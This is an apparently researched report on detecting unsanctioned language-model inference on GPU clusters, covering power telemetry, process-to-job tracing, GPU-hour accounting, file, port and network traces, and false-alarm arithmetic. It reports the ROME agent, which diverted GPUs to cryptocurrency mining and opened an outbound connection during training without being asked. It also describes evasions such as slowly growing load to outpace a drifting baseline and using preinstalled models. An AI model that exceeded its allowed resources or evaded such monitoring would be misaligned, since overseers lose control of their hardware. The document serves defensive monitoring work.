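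Rahman and Tajdari conclude from this that training uses three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. An evader can spread out the energy use or train less, but cannot train the model without the backward pass.

The argument is sound about arithmetic but weaker as a guide to GPU readings, which do not show how many tokens a GPU has processed. Training on 1,000 tokens takes about as much arithmetic as reading a 3,000-token prompt.

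The threefold ratio also fails for decode. Training the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes about 48 billion operations per token. If the H100 in that example sustains 40% of its peak arithmetic rate at 700 W, it trains on roughly 8,200 tokens a second, at 0.085 joules each. Decode for a single user cannot exceed 209 tokens a second, so even at 200 W each token takes at least 0.96 joules. On these assumptions, writing one token takes about eleven times as much energy as training on one. Serving many users together lowers the energy per token, but a small private chatbot would not have many users.

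In a second test, Rahman and Tajdari calculated the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved to or from memory) of 286 configurations that involved no training. In 101 of them, or 35%, it fell within the range for training. Prefill at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly, but decode was well outside that range because it moves so much data. Because of this overlap, they rely on patterns over time.

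These patterns can also mislead, because inference, like training, can repeat the same cycle thousands of times. In Wang and colleagues' steady serving tests, power rose and fell with a period close to the average request time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) warn in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that permitted batch inference, such as a bulk evaluation of a model, may have a cycle like that of training. Their detector, which they tested on simulated power data, finds a periodic schedule but cannot establish its purpose.

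Slow sampling also hides short cycles. At one reading a second, only cycles of two seconds or longer can be measured correctly, and shorter ones show up as false slow cycles. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that large training runs repeat a cycle about once a second. When they slowed their simulated meter from two readings a second to one, detection fell from nearly all runs to a third. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works well at one reading a second, so it presumably relies on slower changes, such as pauses, memory growth and drifts in power. A team with a different fleet would have to check that its own workloads differ from one another in the same ways.

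Permitted and unpermitted inference both consist of forward passes, so unpermitted inference has no distinguishing feature like the backward pass in training. The energy argument gives some reason for optimism to a regulator who permits inference and forbids training, but it doesn't help an employer who permits one chatbot and forbids another.

### Comparing with a reference

Unlike the classifiers described so far, which need examples of every class, a one-class detector needs examples of only one and measures how far each new recording lies from them. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, used this approach on power readings from a single GPU. Its detector learned only from recordings of Llama models being trained. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the Llama recordings.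 Inference lay further away, and so did the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier. BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, fell near the boundary.

The result for Qwen is encouraging, since the detector had no Qwen recordings to learn from. But the test used a single GPU under controlled conditions, and the detector only distinguished kinds of work. To find hidden inference, one would instead record the work permitted on a machine and flag whatever differs greatly from it. This avoids needing examples of every possible misuse. It suits a machine that does the same thing every day much better than a research cluster where people try new programs each week. BERT's position also suggests that an unapproved language model's readings may lie very close to those of an approved one, so the method could miss it.

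*ShadowScope* (2025) is part of a stricter line of work that compares a GPU program's behaviour with a trusted recording of the same program. The comparison tests whether the running program is the one the owner approved, largely regardless of its workload class. A substituted program could therefore fail even if it also performed inference. However, the owner needs a good reference recording for each approved program, and a language server's behaviour varies with the length and number of its requests.

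A much smaller experiment is less direct evidence about inference than it first appears. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (November 2026) took readings from NVIDIA L40S GPUs ten times a second under six conditions: idling, training, inference, mining, bulk copying of data off the GPU, and an attack that repeatedly accesses memory to corrupt it. The six conditions occupied mostly separate regions when plotted by utilisation, power, PCIe traffic, temperature and clock speed.

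The test programs were much simpler than the workloads they were named after. "Inference" was a two-layer network with a 40-millisecond pause between batches, so light that the utilisation reading was zero. "Training" was one large matrix multiplication repeated for five minutes, with no backward pass. Benda and colleagues say the mining program used the same multiplication as the training program, yet the GPU drew only 87 W, compared with 349 W for training, and reported no utilisation. They take this as a signature of mining, but a fault in the set-up could explain it just as well. They made only one short recording per condition and did not test on fresh recordings, so the experiment gives no error rate.

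The memory attack held utilisation at 100% but drew only 237 W, because memory bandwidth limited it. Memory bandwidth also limits decode in a real language model, so decode readings would probably be closer to those of the memory attack than to those of the condition labelled "inference". The paper also reports an earlier attempt on shared GPUs, in which the supposedly idle recordings showed 99% utilisation because other people's jobs were running on the same chips. A classifier can identify the class of work from such readings, but not whether the person who reserved the GPU was running it.

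### Identifying the model

If the class of work is permitted, the next step is to identify the particular model, which is sometimes possible from GPU readings. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attack called Energon, in which an ordinary user with no administrator rights read a GPU's power and temperature through NVML and used them to identify the family of a victim's language model and some of its design settings. The owner of a cluster could use the same method to notice a model that is not on the approved list. In response to the attack, NVIDIA recommended switching off telemetry where customers share a GPU through MIG or use its confidential-computing mode, but this would also take the readings away from a monitoring team.

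*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking a model's size without seeing its weights. It uses Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA developer tool for examining individual kernels, which reads far more detailed counters than NVML does. Given a declared minimum or maximum size, the software searches for a model that would break that limit and still fit the counter readings. If it finds one, the declaration fails.

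sept-usc's *Wave* code repository describes tests with GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on two consumer cards and an H100. Each test of the minimum size used two generated tokens and a declared limit 25% above or below the true size. The tests of the maximum size also included models whose large multiplications had been split into smaller ones. A 25% margin would expose a 70-billion-parameter model on a server approved for an 8-billion-parameter one, but it might well miss a swap between models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

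According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave identifies families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy and adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time. The accuracy figure is best treated with caution because it is hard to match to the repository, where the tests concern model size. The overhead rules out routine monitoring, since an answer that normally takes one second would take between 13 and 54 seconds, and customers would notice. An auditor might still use Wave for a brief spot check on a server taken out of service, but an operator who knows when the check will happen can load the approved model beforehand.

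Kernel-level measurements may allow even finer distinctions. *RouteScan* (2026) studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parts. Different prompts send different amounts of work to each part, and the sizes of the kernels reflect this. The study compared harmful prompts with harmless versions of the same sentences. The two groups overlapped substantially in a general map of the measurements, but a method that looks for the line dividing them reached an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) This gives a detector some evidence about what people are asking, but harmless prompts can still be unauthorized, as when an employee uses an unapproved chatbot to write ordinary emails.

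### Where the class of work is enough

The value of an "inference" label depends on what else the machine is allowed to do. Let $r$ be the share of unsanctioned inference windows that a classifier labels as inference, and $f$ the share of permitted windows that it also labels as inference. By Bayes' rule, the label multiplies the odds that a window is unsanctioned inference by $r/f$.

On a rendering farm, permitted work is not inference, so $f$ comes only from classification mistakes. If a classifier recognised inference as well as Rahman and Tajdari's recognised training, with $r = 0.989$ and $f = 0.0306$, each inference label would multiply the odds that the work is unsanctioned by about 32. On a cluster dedicated to serving language models, almost all permitted windows are inference too, so $r/f$ is close to 1 and the label barely changes the odds.

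The rendering farm is the favourable case, but many modern renderers use a small neural network to remove noise from images, which is itself inference. A sensible rule would therefore forbid language models rather than all inference, and the classifier would need recordings of the studio's own renderer, including noise removal. Hours of heavy memory traffic with little tensor activity, on a machine that should be drawing frames, would then be a good reason to investigate.

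If nobody has permission to use a workstation at night, any sustained load is a breach, and the alarm needs no classifier. Classifying the load still helps in choosing a response, since a forgotten rendering job, a cryptocurrency miner and an intruder's language model need to be handled differently. The alarm could miss a model that answers only a few questions an hour, because the GPU would look idle in most measurement windows.

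On a cluster reserved for training, detecting inference does not by itself establish a breach. Developers regularly pause training to evaluate a half-trained model, and evaluation is inference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, which the program scores and uses to adjust the weights, so a permitted training job can spend much of its time in decode. The rule has to allow for these phases, and a classifier that works on 30-second windows cannot distinguish them from someone's private chatbot without the job's schedule.

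On a model-serving cluster, the useful readings are those that depend on which model is running. If the owner has approved two models and runs each on its own machines, a third model of a very different size could stand out in memory use, power or a Wave-style check. This would catch an intruder who installs a model on the owner's servers, but not someone who sends private requests to an approved model. Those requests add to the load, but detecting them requires a count of the requests the owner meant to serve.

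## Matching GPU use to permitted jobs and processes

GPU activity doesn't show whether a job was permitted, so a monitoring team that finds a language model running on a GPU must check it against a separate record of what the organisation allowed. The record can be a simple rule, such as a ban on running language models on forty particular machines, or a detailed list of permitted jobs with the user, GPUs, hours and program for each. Commercial detection tools also need such a record. For example, Splunk's *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution*, a ready-made search for security logs, looks for programs commonly used to run language models on Windows computers. Its description refers to "unauthorized" programs, but the search only matches names, so it flags approved and unapproved use alike. Splunk advises customers to list the approved programs and users in each department before treating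 a match as an incident.

A team can trace each busy GPU to a person and a job, or check whether the permitted work adds up to the GPU time it measured.

### From a busy GPU to a named job

Tracing starts with the driver, which lists the processes, or running programs, using each GPU. The operating system gives each process a number. NVML reports these numbers and the GPU memory each process holds, and it can estimate how much each has used the GPU in the last few moments.

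A team that reads the list of GPU processes once a minute will miss any process that starts and finishes between readings. NVIDIA's driver has an accounting mode that keeps a short summary of each process after it ends, including its running time and peak memory. But the mode is off by default, and it overwrites its oldest entries when its buffer fills. Operating systems also reuse process IDs, so the team has to record each process's start time with its ID or it may blame the wrong program.

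Many processes on shared machines run in containers. A container bundles a program with the libraries it needs and runs it apart from other programs. Linux, which most GPU servers use, sorts processes into control groups to limit their memory and processor time, and container software creates a group for each container. The group's name normally includes the container's identifier, so a monitoring program can use a process's number to find its container. It has to do this from the host machine because processes have different numbers inside a container, and nvidia-smi often lists no processes when run there.

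The link from a container to a person is weaker. Every process belongs to a user account, but programs in containers often run under the administrator's account or a generic one, regardless of who requested them. A model server also runs under one account for all its users, and an intruder who breaks into the server may gain the use of that account. On a honeypot, a decoy that attackers mistake for a real system, Akamai found malware that could run commands as the owner of the process for Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. Anyone who traced those commands by account name would have ended up at the model server's administrator.

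The scheduler's job record is the more reliable way to find the person. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, and Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage containers, both place a job's processes in control groups named after the job. A GPU process outside any such group has no job record. Somebody may have logged in to the machine directly or started a container through a background service that the scheduler doesn't track, or an administrator may be testing a GPU after a repair.

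Even a job with a valid record may be using a GPU it wasn't assigned. A job assigned one GPU in an eight-GPU server can use all eight unless the administrator has set the scheduler to block access to the others. Some monitoring set-ups hide this misuse. For example, NVIDIA's standard tool for exporting DCGM readings can label each GPU with the job that Kubernetes assigned to it, so a stray process's activity on that GPU is attributed to the assigned job.

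Matching a job to its purpose is the least reliable step. A typical job record lists a name, four GPUs, twelve hours and a script called train.sh, which can start any program. Suppose an employee with a genuine fine-tuning project finishes early and uses the last two hours of the reservation for a private chatbot. The chatbot's process would still belong to the right container, the right user and an approved job. Some organisations also record a fingerprint of the container's contents, which shows whether the approved software was in it at the start but doesn't cover anything the program downloads later.

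On shared GPUs, the team also has to divide GPU time among processes. Two processes can each keep a kernel running for the same hour on the same GPU, so adding their times gives two hours of use from one GPU-hour. Any rule for splitting the hour is partly a convention. A cloud provider whose customer controls the virtual machine can usually trace the GPU only to the customer. An intruder with administrator rights can remove a process from the process list.

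### One day's account

The comparison by quantity avoids some of these problems because it needs no process names. Let $H$ be the GPU-hours that monitoring measured as busy, $N$ the number of tokens in the request logs, and $r$ the number of tokens a second that one GPU produced in a benchmark. The unexplained load $U$ is then

$$U = H - \frac{N}{3600\,r}.$$

Suppose a company serves one model on 40 GPUs and logs 7.2 billion output tokens in a day. At a benchmarked 2,500 output tokens a second per GPU, that should have taken 800 GPU-hours. Monitoring measured 880, which leaves 80 unexplained, the equivalent of 3.3 GPUs running all day. A hidden model running at the benchmark speed could have generated 720 million tokens in that time, or about 540 million words.

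$U$ could arise without a hidden model, because it is a small difference between two large numbers and one of them depends entirely on the benchmark. If the GPUs averaged 2,273 tokens a second that day instead of 2,500, a shortfall of 9%, the slower rate would account for all of $U$.

That could easily happen. Suppose the company runs the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples on H100s, and the benchmark used 700-token prompts and 300-token answers. The day's log then contains 24 million requests, each of which should take 0.12 seconds of GPU time. Dividing 80 GPU-hours among those requests gives 12 milliseconds each.

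Longer prompts could account for those 12 milliseconds without increasing the count of answer tokens. If the H100 sustains 40% of its peak arithmetic rate, prefill takes about 0.04 milliseconds per token, so 12 milliseconds is enough to process 300 more prompt tokens. Users who began pasting a long email into each question could explain the extra time. A software update could have the same effect if it stopped the server from reusing stored results for a 300-token instruction at the top of every prompt, in which case the prompts in the log would look the same as the day before.

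Poorer batching has the same effect. Prefill takes about 28 of the 120 milliseconds, which leaves about 92 for decode. If the GPU reads its memory at full speed, that means an average of 17.5 users share each pass through the model. With 15.3 users, each answer takes 12 milliseconds more GPU time, because fewer users share each read of the weights. The average could fall that far on a quiet evening, or if an operator left too many servers on.

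| What changed | Change that would add 80 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Longer prompts | From 700 tokens to about 1,000 on average |
| Smaller batches | From 17.5 users per pass to 15.3 on average |
| Requests missing from the log | 2.4 million, or one in eleven of the true total |
| A hidden model | 3.3 GPUs busy all day |

Requests can be missing from logs for ordinary reasons. Some servers don't log automatic health checks, or drop the record when a user closes the window before the answer is complete. With a reasoning model, the gap can be far larger than 10% if the log counts only the visible answer.

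The number of requests a GPU can run at once also depends on the type of GPU. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, an experiment with self-spreading software, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) could run roughly six requests at once on each RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU but only about three on each A100. The limit depended on how much memory was left for the key-value cache after the model had loaded. A benchmark from one type of GPU is therefore a poor guide to another, and a fleet that mixes the two needs a separate $r$ for each.

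The errors can also cancel out. If prompts were shorter than in the benchmark and the permitted work took only 720 hours, a hidden model could use another 80 hours and the total would still match the expected 800.

Splitting the account by GPU and by hour makes it more informative. If all 40 GPUs were busy for two hours longer than expected, the benchmark is probably wrong. If four GPUs were busy for 20 hours each on servers that logged no requests, a wrong benchmark is not a good explanation, though a forgotten test might be. It also helps to log prompt tokens and answer tokens separately, because in this example an answer token takes about seven and a half times as much GPU time as a prompt token. The most direct check is to replay a sample of the day's requests on a spare GPU with the same software and measure the throughput for that day's mix. The smallest remainder that deserves attention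 depends on how much the account varies between ordinary days.

The scheduler's records cannot replace the request log here. They would show that the serving team had reserved all 40 GPUs for the whole day, or 960 GPU-hours, which is more than the 880 measured. The reservation would therefore seem to account for all the use, even if someone on the serving team had run a second model when the GPUs were otherwise idle.

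### Processes, files, ports and traffic

A running model also leaves other traces on the machine and the network. These can help identify what caused 80 unexplained hours of GPU use, though each can also have innocent causes.

The most direct sign of unsanctioned inference is an unfamiliar process that holds several gigabytes of GPU memory. An unrecorded training job or a researcher's forgotten notebook would look the same. Splunk also lists desktop programs that include a model, such as coding plug-ins, as possible false alarms. Its rule looks for eleven program names, including Ollama and LM Studio, a similar program with a graphical interface. It also checks the original name stored inside a program file, so renaming a copy of Ollama does not hide it. Unrelated programs can match by accident. Splunk gives the example of "janimation", which contains the name of Jan, an application that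 runs models.

The rule suits office computers better than GPU fleets because it covers only Windows and its eleven names do not include vLLM, which ran the models in several of the power measurements described earlier. Splunk supplies the rule switched off, as a tool for analysts searching for problems rather than as an alarm.

Large weight files are another trace of inference. Splunk's *LLM Model File Creation* searches for new files with endings such as .gguf and .safetensors, two common formats for weights. But approved developers, automated pipelines and applications that store models for their own use also create such files. On a training cluster, a job may write one every time it saves its progress.

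This rule triggers when a file appears, so loading a model already on a shared drive does not trigger it. Disk metrics may show the model loading as a long burst of reads, but a restarted server or a training job opening its dataset causes a similar burst. Linux also tends to keep recently read files in spare main memory, so starting the same model a second time may read very little from disk.

A model that serves other programs usually opens a port, a numbered address on the machine where it accepts connections. Soto's *From Discovery to Defense*, a guide from Splunk's threat research team, lists the usual port numbers, such as 11434 for Ollama, 1234 for LM Studio, and 8000 or 8080 for llama.cpp, the engine inside both. Many web applications also use 8000 and 8080, so finding one of those ports open is weak evidence of a model server. A team can test whether the port accepts the request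 format that most model servers share. This shows whether a model is there, but not who approved it. Port checks can also miss a program that runs a model without serving other programs, such as one that processes a folder of documents overnight.

Soto suggests watching network traffic for connections to huggingface.co and ollama.ai, where people download models. But researchers also fetch datasets from Hugging Face, and some software libraries contact it automatically to check for newer versions. Heavy outbound traffic from a GPU server may just be a backup.

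Outside attackers can also trigger outbound connections. GreyNoise ran decoy Ollama servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, attackers abused the model download function to make the servers connect to the attackers' own machines. A permitted model server that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar address may therefore be the target of a probe and not be running any hidden inference.

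Several traces together are stronger evidence than one alone. Suppose a process takes 5 GB of GPU memory, a 4 GB .gguf file appears and port 11434 opens, all within a few minutes. These traces leave little doubt that someone has started a model with Ollama, but the team still has to check whether that person is on the list of approved users. One of Soto's searches helps with this because it groups the programs by logon session, which gives the team an account name to look up.

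### What exposed the ROME agent

Network traffic exposed one real diversion of GPU capacity. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how developers used reinforcement learning on Alibaba Cloud's servers to train ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs software. During training, the agent attempted many tasks by running commands in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to contain it.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI agent, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. When the violations kept returning at irregular times, they compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and records of the agent's activity during training. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the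 agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs contained the commands. The agent had opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone bypass the firewall's inbound controls, and had used some of its GPU capacity for mining, without being asked to do either.

GPU load did not trigger the first warning. The developers were able to check it, since their sandbox software could report the resource use of any running sandbox. But the paper gives no GPU readings for the mining and does not report how much capacity the agent diverted or for how long. It is therefore impossible to tell whether GPU monitoring would have caught the diversion sooner, later or not at all. Tracing the process would probably not have been enough, because the agent was running inside the approved training job that the GPUs belonged to.

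A firewall would be less likely to catch hidden inference than mining. Mining software normally has to communicate with other computers to receive work and submit results, and that traffic is recognisable. A model with its weights on the local disk can run for hours without sending anything outside. If the ROME agent had used the GPUs for private inference, it would also have been hard to separate from the training itself, since reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. The second half of the investigation, in which the developers matched times across three independent records, would still have worked.

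An experiment that Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto published in June 2026 leads to similar advice. They built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, that could run an open-weight model on GPU machines it had taken over. In a separate test of this ability, the worm set up the model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). The worm already had administrator credentials for each machine, so the figure measures only how often the installation worked. In the main experiments, all inference ran on a shared pool of GPUs because the researchers didn't have enough to put one in every simulated machine that needed it.

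The test network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and the worm did not try to hide its use of the hardware. The 68.8% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a stolen model would go unnoticed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes the experiment as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation.

Guan and colleagues suggest using network monitoring and intrusion detection to find worms like theirs, which made regular connections on unusual ports, added login keys to machines and used the same credentials on one host after another. They warn that their worm left these signs because they built in no concealment, and a more careful attacker might leave none. They offer no advice about GPU load. However, on a GPU machine that should have been idle, matching GPU use to permitted jobs would probably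 make a stolen model easy to find, since its process would have no job record and all of the GPU use would be unexplained.

### Requests to a permitted server

An intruder who sends requests to a model that the owner already runs leaves much less evidence. Markovic's article about the agent that takes over exposed models describes a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service, which the security firm Symantec ran in the summer of 2026. The agent's operators mistook it for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt. The prompt contained instructions to plan and direct break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, along with about 74 tool definitions.

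On a real server, this prompt would have left no new process, weight file or open port. At the 0.12 seconds per request used earlier, a run of 100,000 steps would take about 3.3 GPU-hours, and probably several times that, since prompts with 74 tool definitions are long. But the server would log every request, so the formula would subtract that time along with everyone else's, and the run would add no unexplained GPU use to the day's total.

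Logged requests are not necessarily permitted, so the account should subtract only those from a known user or application with permission. To identify them, the server must require a key or a login. Without either, the log may contain little more than network addresses, which are weak identifiers. Symantec's decoy received a second request a day after the first, from a different address, asking the model to decode a command that turned out to install mining software.

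Looking for unfamiliar addresses would also produce a lot of noise. The honeypot logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for configuration files, and few of those would use a GPU. The honeypot only imitated a model, so the case provides no GPU readings.

Other decoys have attracted similar use. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy servers as the model behind their own hacking or reverse-engineering tools. Sysdig saw an attacker do much the same on 12 June. Sysdig also cites independent researchers who counted roughly 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in more than 130 countries. Some of these probably have no GPU, since Ollama also runs on ordinary processors.

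If an intruder has a stolen key, or an employee uses a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, the identity check succeeds and the only remaining evidence is the pattern of requests. A chatbot for the accounts department would not normally receive prompts full of tool definitions, or a request every few seconds all night. A team can record the length of each prompt, the number of tools and the time of each request without reading what people write. It would still need to know how the department normally uses the chatbot, and a legitimate new agent in the department could produce the same pattern.

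### A model that is already installed

Attackers can also use a model that is already on the victim's machine. Security specialists call it "living off the land" when intruders use the legitimate programs they find on a computer, which gives defenders fewer foreign files to notice. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory paper *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins et al., 2025) predicts that language models on personal devices will become part of this practice.

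Clark's *Import AI 432* describes prototype malware that the security company Dreadnode built in 2025. The malware used a small language model on the victim's computer to look for a way to gain administrator rights, with no outside server directing it. Its developer pointed out that Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with special hardware for AI, come with a model installed. Malware on such a machine would not need to download weights or bring its own software to run them.

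The prototype reached its goal only after some help with the prompt and tools. Its developer used a gaming desktop and Phi-3-mini, an open-weight model from Microsoft. The test therefore seems to have shown that a small local model is capable enough, but not that the factory-installed one can be taken over. Clark adds that most computers have neither a built-in model nor a chip powerful enough to run one.

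Nearly all the traces described above would be missing on a Copilot+ PC. No weight file appears, no port has to open and no traffic has to leave the machine. Splunk's list of program names does not include ONNX Runtime, the software that ran the model in the prototype. GPU readings might not change, because these computers can run models on a separate chip, the neural processing unit, which has its own counters. The remaining sign is a process that has loaded a language model with no obvious reason to use one. Finding it requires a record of which programs normally load language models, and that list is growing as software companies add AI features to ordinary applications.

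When the installed model runs as a separate service, the evidence is a connection between two programs. PromptLock, a proof-of-concept ransomware program, sent its requests to a locally hosted model through Ollama. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* advises defenders to restrict which programs can reach such a service and to treat it as a critical asset. The GPU load would appear under Ollama in the process list, and the owner may well have approved Ollama, so the team would have to check which program was connected to it.

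Many shared clusters keep approved models in a folder that every user can read, so that users don't each have to download a copy. A user who has reserved a GPU for image processing can load one of these models without leaving a download or new file for the team to find. The process also belongs to the right user and the right job, so only the GPU's behaviour conflicts with the declared purpose. To detect the inference, the team would have to notice that a job recorded as image processing keeps the memory busy and the tensor cores nearly idle for hours.

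## False alarms across a large fleet

A rule that flags jobs presented as image processing when they keep memory busy and tensor cores idle will catch some hidden language models, but it will also flag some genuine image processing. An occasional mistake does little harm on one machine, but across thousands of machines, where hidden inference is rare, most alerts can be false even if the detector has a low error rate.

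### Precision when hidden inference is rare

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the share of GPUs that run hidden inference, $\pi$, on the detector's recall, $r$, and on its false-positive rate, $f$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a company tests each of its 10,000 GPUs once, and 10 of them are running hidden inference. Rahman and Tajdari measured a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%, but their detector looked for training, so the rates only illustrate the arithmetic. A detector with those rates would flag about 10 GPUs correctly and 306 wrongly, so only about 3% of the flagged GPUs would be running hidden inference.

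Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.39% with the same recall and false-positive rate. Their precision is higher only because the target workload is much more common in their data. Their three figures together imply that a little over half of their test windows came from training runs, while only one GPU in a thousand in the company's fleet runs the target workload.

| GPUs with hidden inference, out of 10,000 | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision |
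|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 306 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,360 (the mix in the test data) | 5,301 | 142 | 97% |

Better recall would hardly help, since catching all ten hidden models every time would raise precision only from 3.1% to 3.2%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alerts to be right, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten to be right. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each window a probability, so its user can require a higher probability before raising an alert, as Rahman and Tajdari expect a cloud provider to do. That lowers the false-positive rate but also reduces recall. Tests on training can't show how much recall would remain for hidden inference at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The example is also generous in assuming that permitted work rarely looks like inference.

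*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought this argument into computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the standard medical example. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

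He then imagined a small network that writes a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten entries. Treating every ten entries as one event gives 100,000 events a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests. The anomaly detectors, which flag unusual activity, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the required rate.

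A precision of 50% may still be too low in practice. There were no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so Axelsson drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and other industrial plants. He concluded that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. He also repeated advice from 1948 about burglar alarms, that an intruder should break in during normal work, when the guards are used to false alarms and respond less carefully.

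### Millions of tests a day

The example tests each GPU once, but fleet monitoring is continuous. Using 30-second windows means 2,880 tests per GPU per day, or 28.8 million across this fleet. A false-positive rate of 3.06% would then produce about 880,000 false flags a day. Rahman and Tajdari started a new window every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows overlapped by half. That schedule would double both fleet totals.

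If errors occurred at random, each GPU doing only permitted work would get about 88 false flags a day, so an alarm triggered by a single flag would go off for every GPU in the fleet. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window, about 94% of these GPUs would be falsely flagged at least once a day. The rate would have to be about one in three million windows for half of the GPUs flagged in a day to be running hidden inference.

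A false-positive rate therefore means little unless we know whether it applies to a window, a job or a day. Axelsson calls this the unit-of-analysis problem, which is the question of how much data a detector must examine before it can detect an intrusion or be said to have missed one.

Real errors are not random, because a job repeats the same steps on similar data. A renderer whose noise removal resembles decode at 10:00 will probably still resemble it at 10:01. At the extreme, all 880,000 false flags could come from the same 306 GPUs, flagged in every window of the day. The monitoring team would then have 306 jobs to examine.

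Software can group the flags so that each job raises one alert. *INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, 2026) describes a system for research clusters that merges readings taken once a minute into episodes, removes duplicates and explains each episode to the operator. On data from working clusters with deliberately added faults, it balanced precision and recall better than every method Kadel compared it with. The system looks for failing equipment and wasted energy, so these results are evidence about grouping alerts but don't provide an error rate for detecting hidden inference. Grouping also doesn't change the proportion of flagged jobs that are hidden models. If 306 permitted jobs and 10 hidden models each raise one alert, precision is still 3%.

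Another remedy is to wait for several flags in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three would cube the false-positive rate and cut false alerts from 880,000 a day to about 800. Recall would fall only from 98.9% to 96.7%, and alerts would come a minute later. But if each false flag on a permitted job had a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next window, about 714,000 false alerts a day would remain. The gain depends almost entirely on how strongly errors cluster, which a team can learn only from its own jobs.

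Requiring three consecutive windows also causes missed detections. A model that works for 40 seconds and then waits for ten minutes may never fill three windows in a row. Misses cluster by job, as false alarms do, so if a hidden model's readings look like rendering, checking more windows from that model does little to help detect it.

### Permitted work that looks suspicious

Some false alarms are random noise, but many come from ordinary work that really does resemble unsanctioned inference.

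Notebooks, interactive documents in which researchers run code a piece at a time, are probably the most common source of false alarms on research clusters. A researcher might load an open-weight model to try an idea, ask it a few questions and leave the notebook open. The model still occupies 16 GB of memory, and its GPU activity is short bursts of decode between long idle periods, the same pattern a private chatbot would produce.

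Model evaluation can run steady decode for hours on GPUs reserved for training, and it may start automatically overnight when a training run finishes. As a health check after replacing a faulty part, an administrator may also run a short language-model benchmark outside the scheduler on every GPU in a rack, which starts unrecorded inference on all of them at once.

Failing hardware can also trigger alerts meant to catch intruders. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of early warnings on a working GPU cluster, argues that some failures show up mainly as missing readings and faults in the monitoring system. A team that treats every gap in the telemetry as tampering will therefore spend some of its time investigating broken GPUs.

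When a developer releases a new open-weight model, dozens of employees may download it on the same day. Its memory use, power curve and file names will match nothing on record. If the employer allows people to try new models, these downloads are all permitted, and an intruder who installs a model that afternoon is one unfamiliar case among dozens. Growth in demand also makes permitted use look unfamiliar, but over a longer period. If an internal chatbot's users double in a fortnight, GPUs that were idle in the evenings become busy, and those kept in reserve begin to run at full load.

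Such events set off many false alerts at once. A yearly average of 3% could include quiet weeks and a few afternoons when the team receives more alerts than it can read.

### Baselines that drift

Many detectors compare each reading with a baseline, a summary of what is normal for a machine or a kind of job. A baseline becomes outdated if the permitted work changes and nobody updates it. If a team records its baseline in March, when its GPUs average 250 W, and then switches to a larger model that averages 400 W, readings will average 150 W above the baseline. If the detector flags every GPU as a result, the team can't tell from the alarms which ones, if any, are running a second, unsanctioned model.

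The usual cure is to keep updating the baseline. One simple method moves it a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each day's average reading $x_t$:

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - b_{t-1}).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, both permitted and unsanctioned changes stop raising alerts after a few weeks. If a hidden model adds 100 W to a GPU's daily average, that average is 100 W above the baseline on the first day, 48 W above it a week later, and less than 10 W above it after 22 days.

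An intruder who adds load slowly can go undetected. If the hidden load grows by $g$ watts a day, the measured load never exceeds the baseline by more than $g/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and growth of 2 W a day, that limit is 20 W, so an alarm set at 30 W would not go off while the hidden load climbed to 100 W over 50 days. Axelsson listed this weakness of anomaly detection in 2000, noting that an attacker could train the detector to treat his activity as normal.

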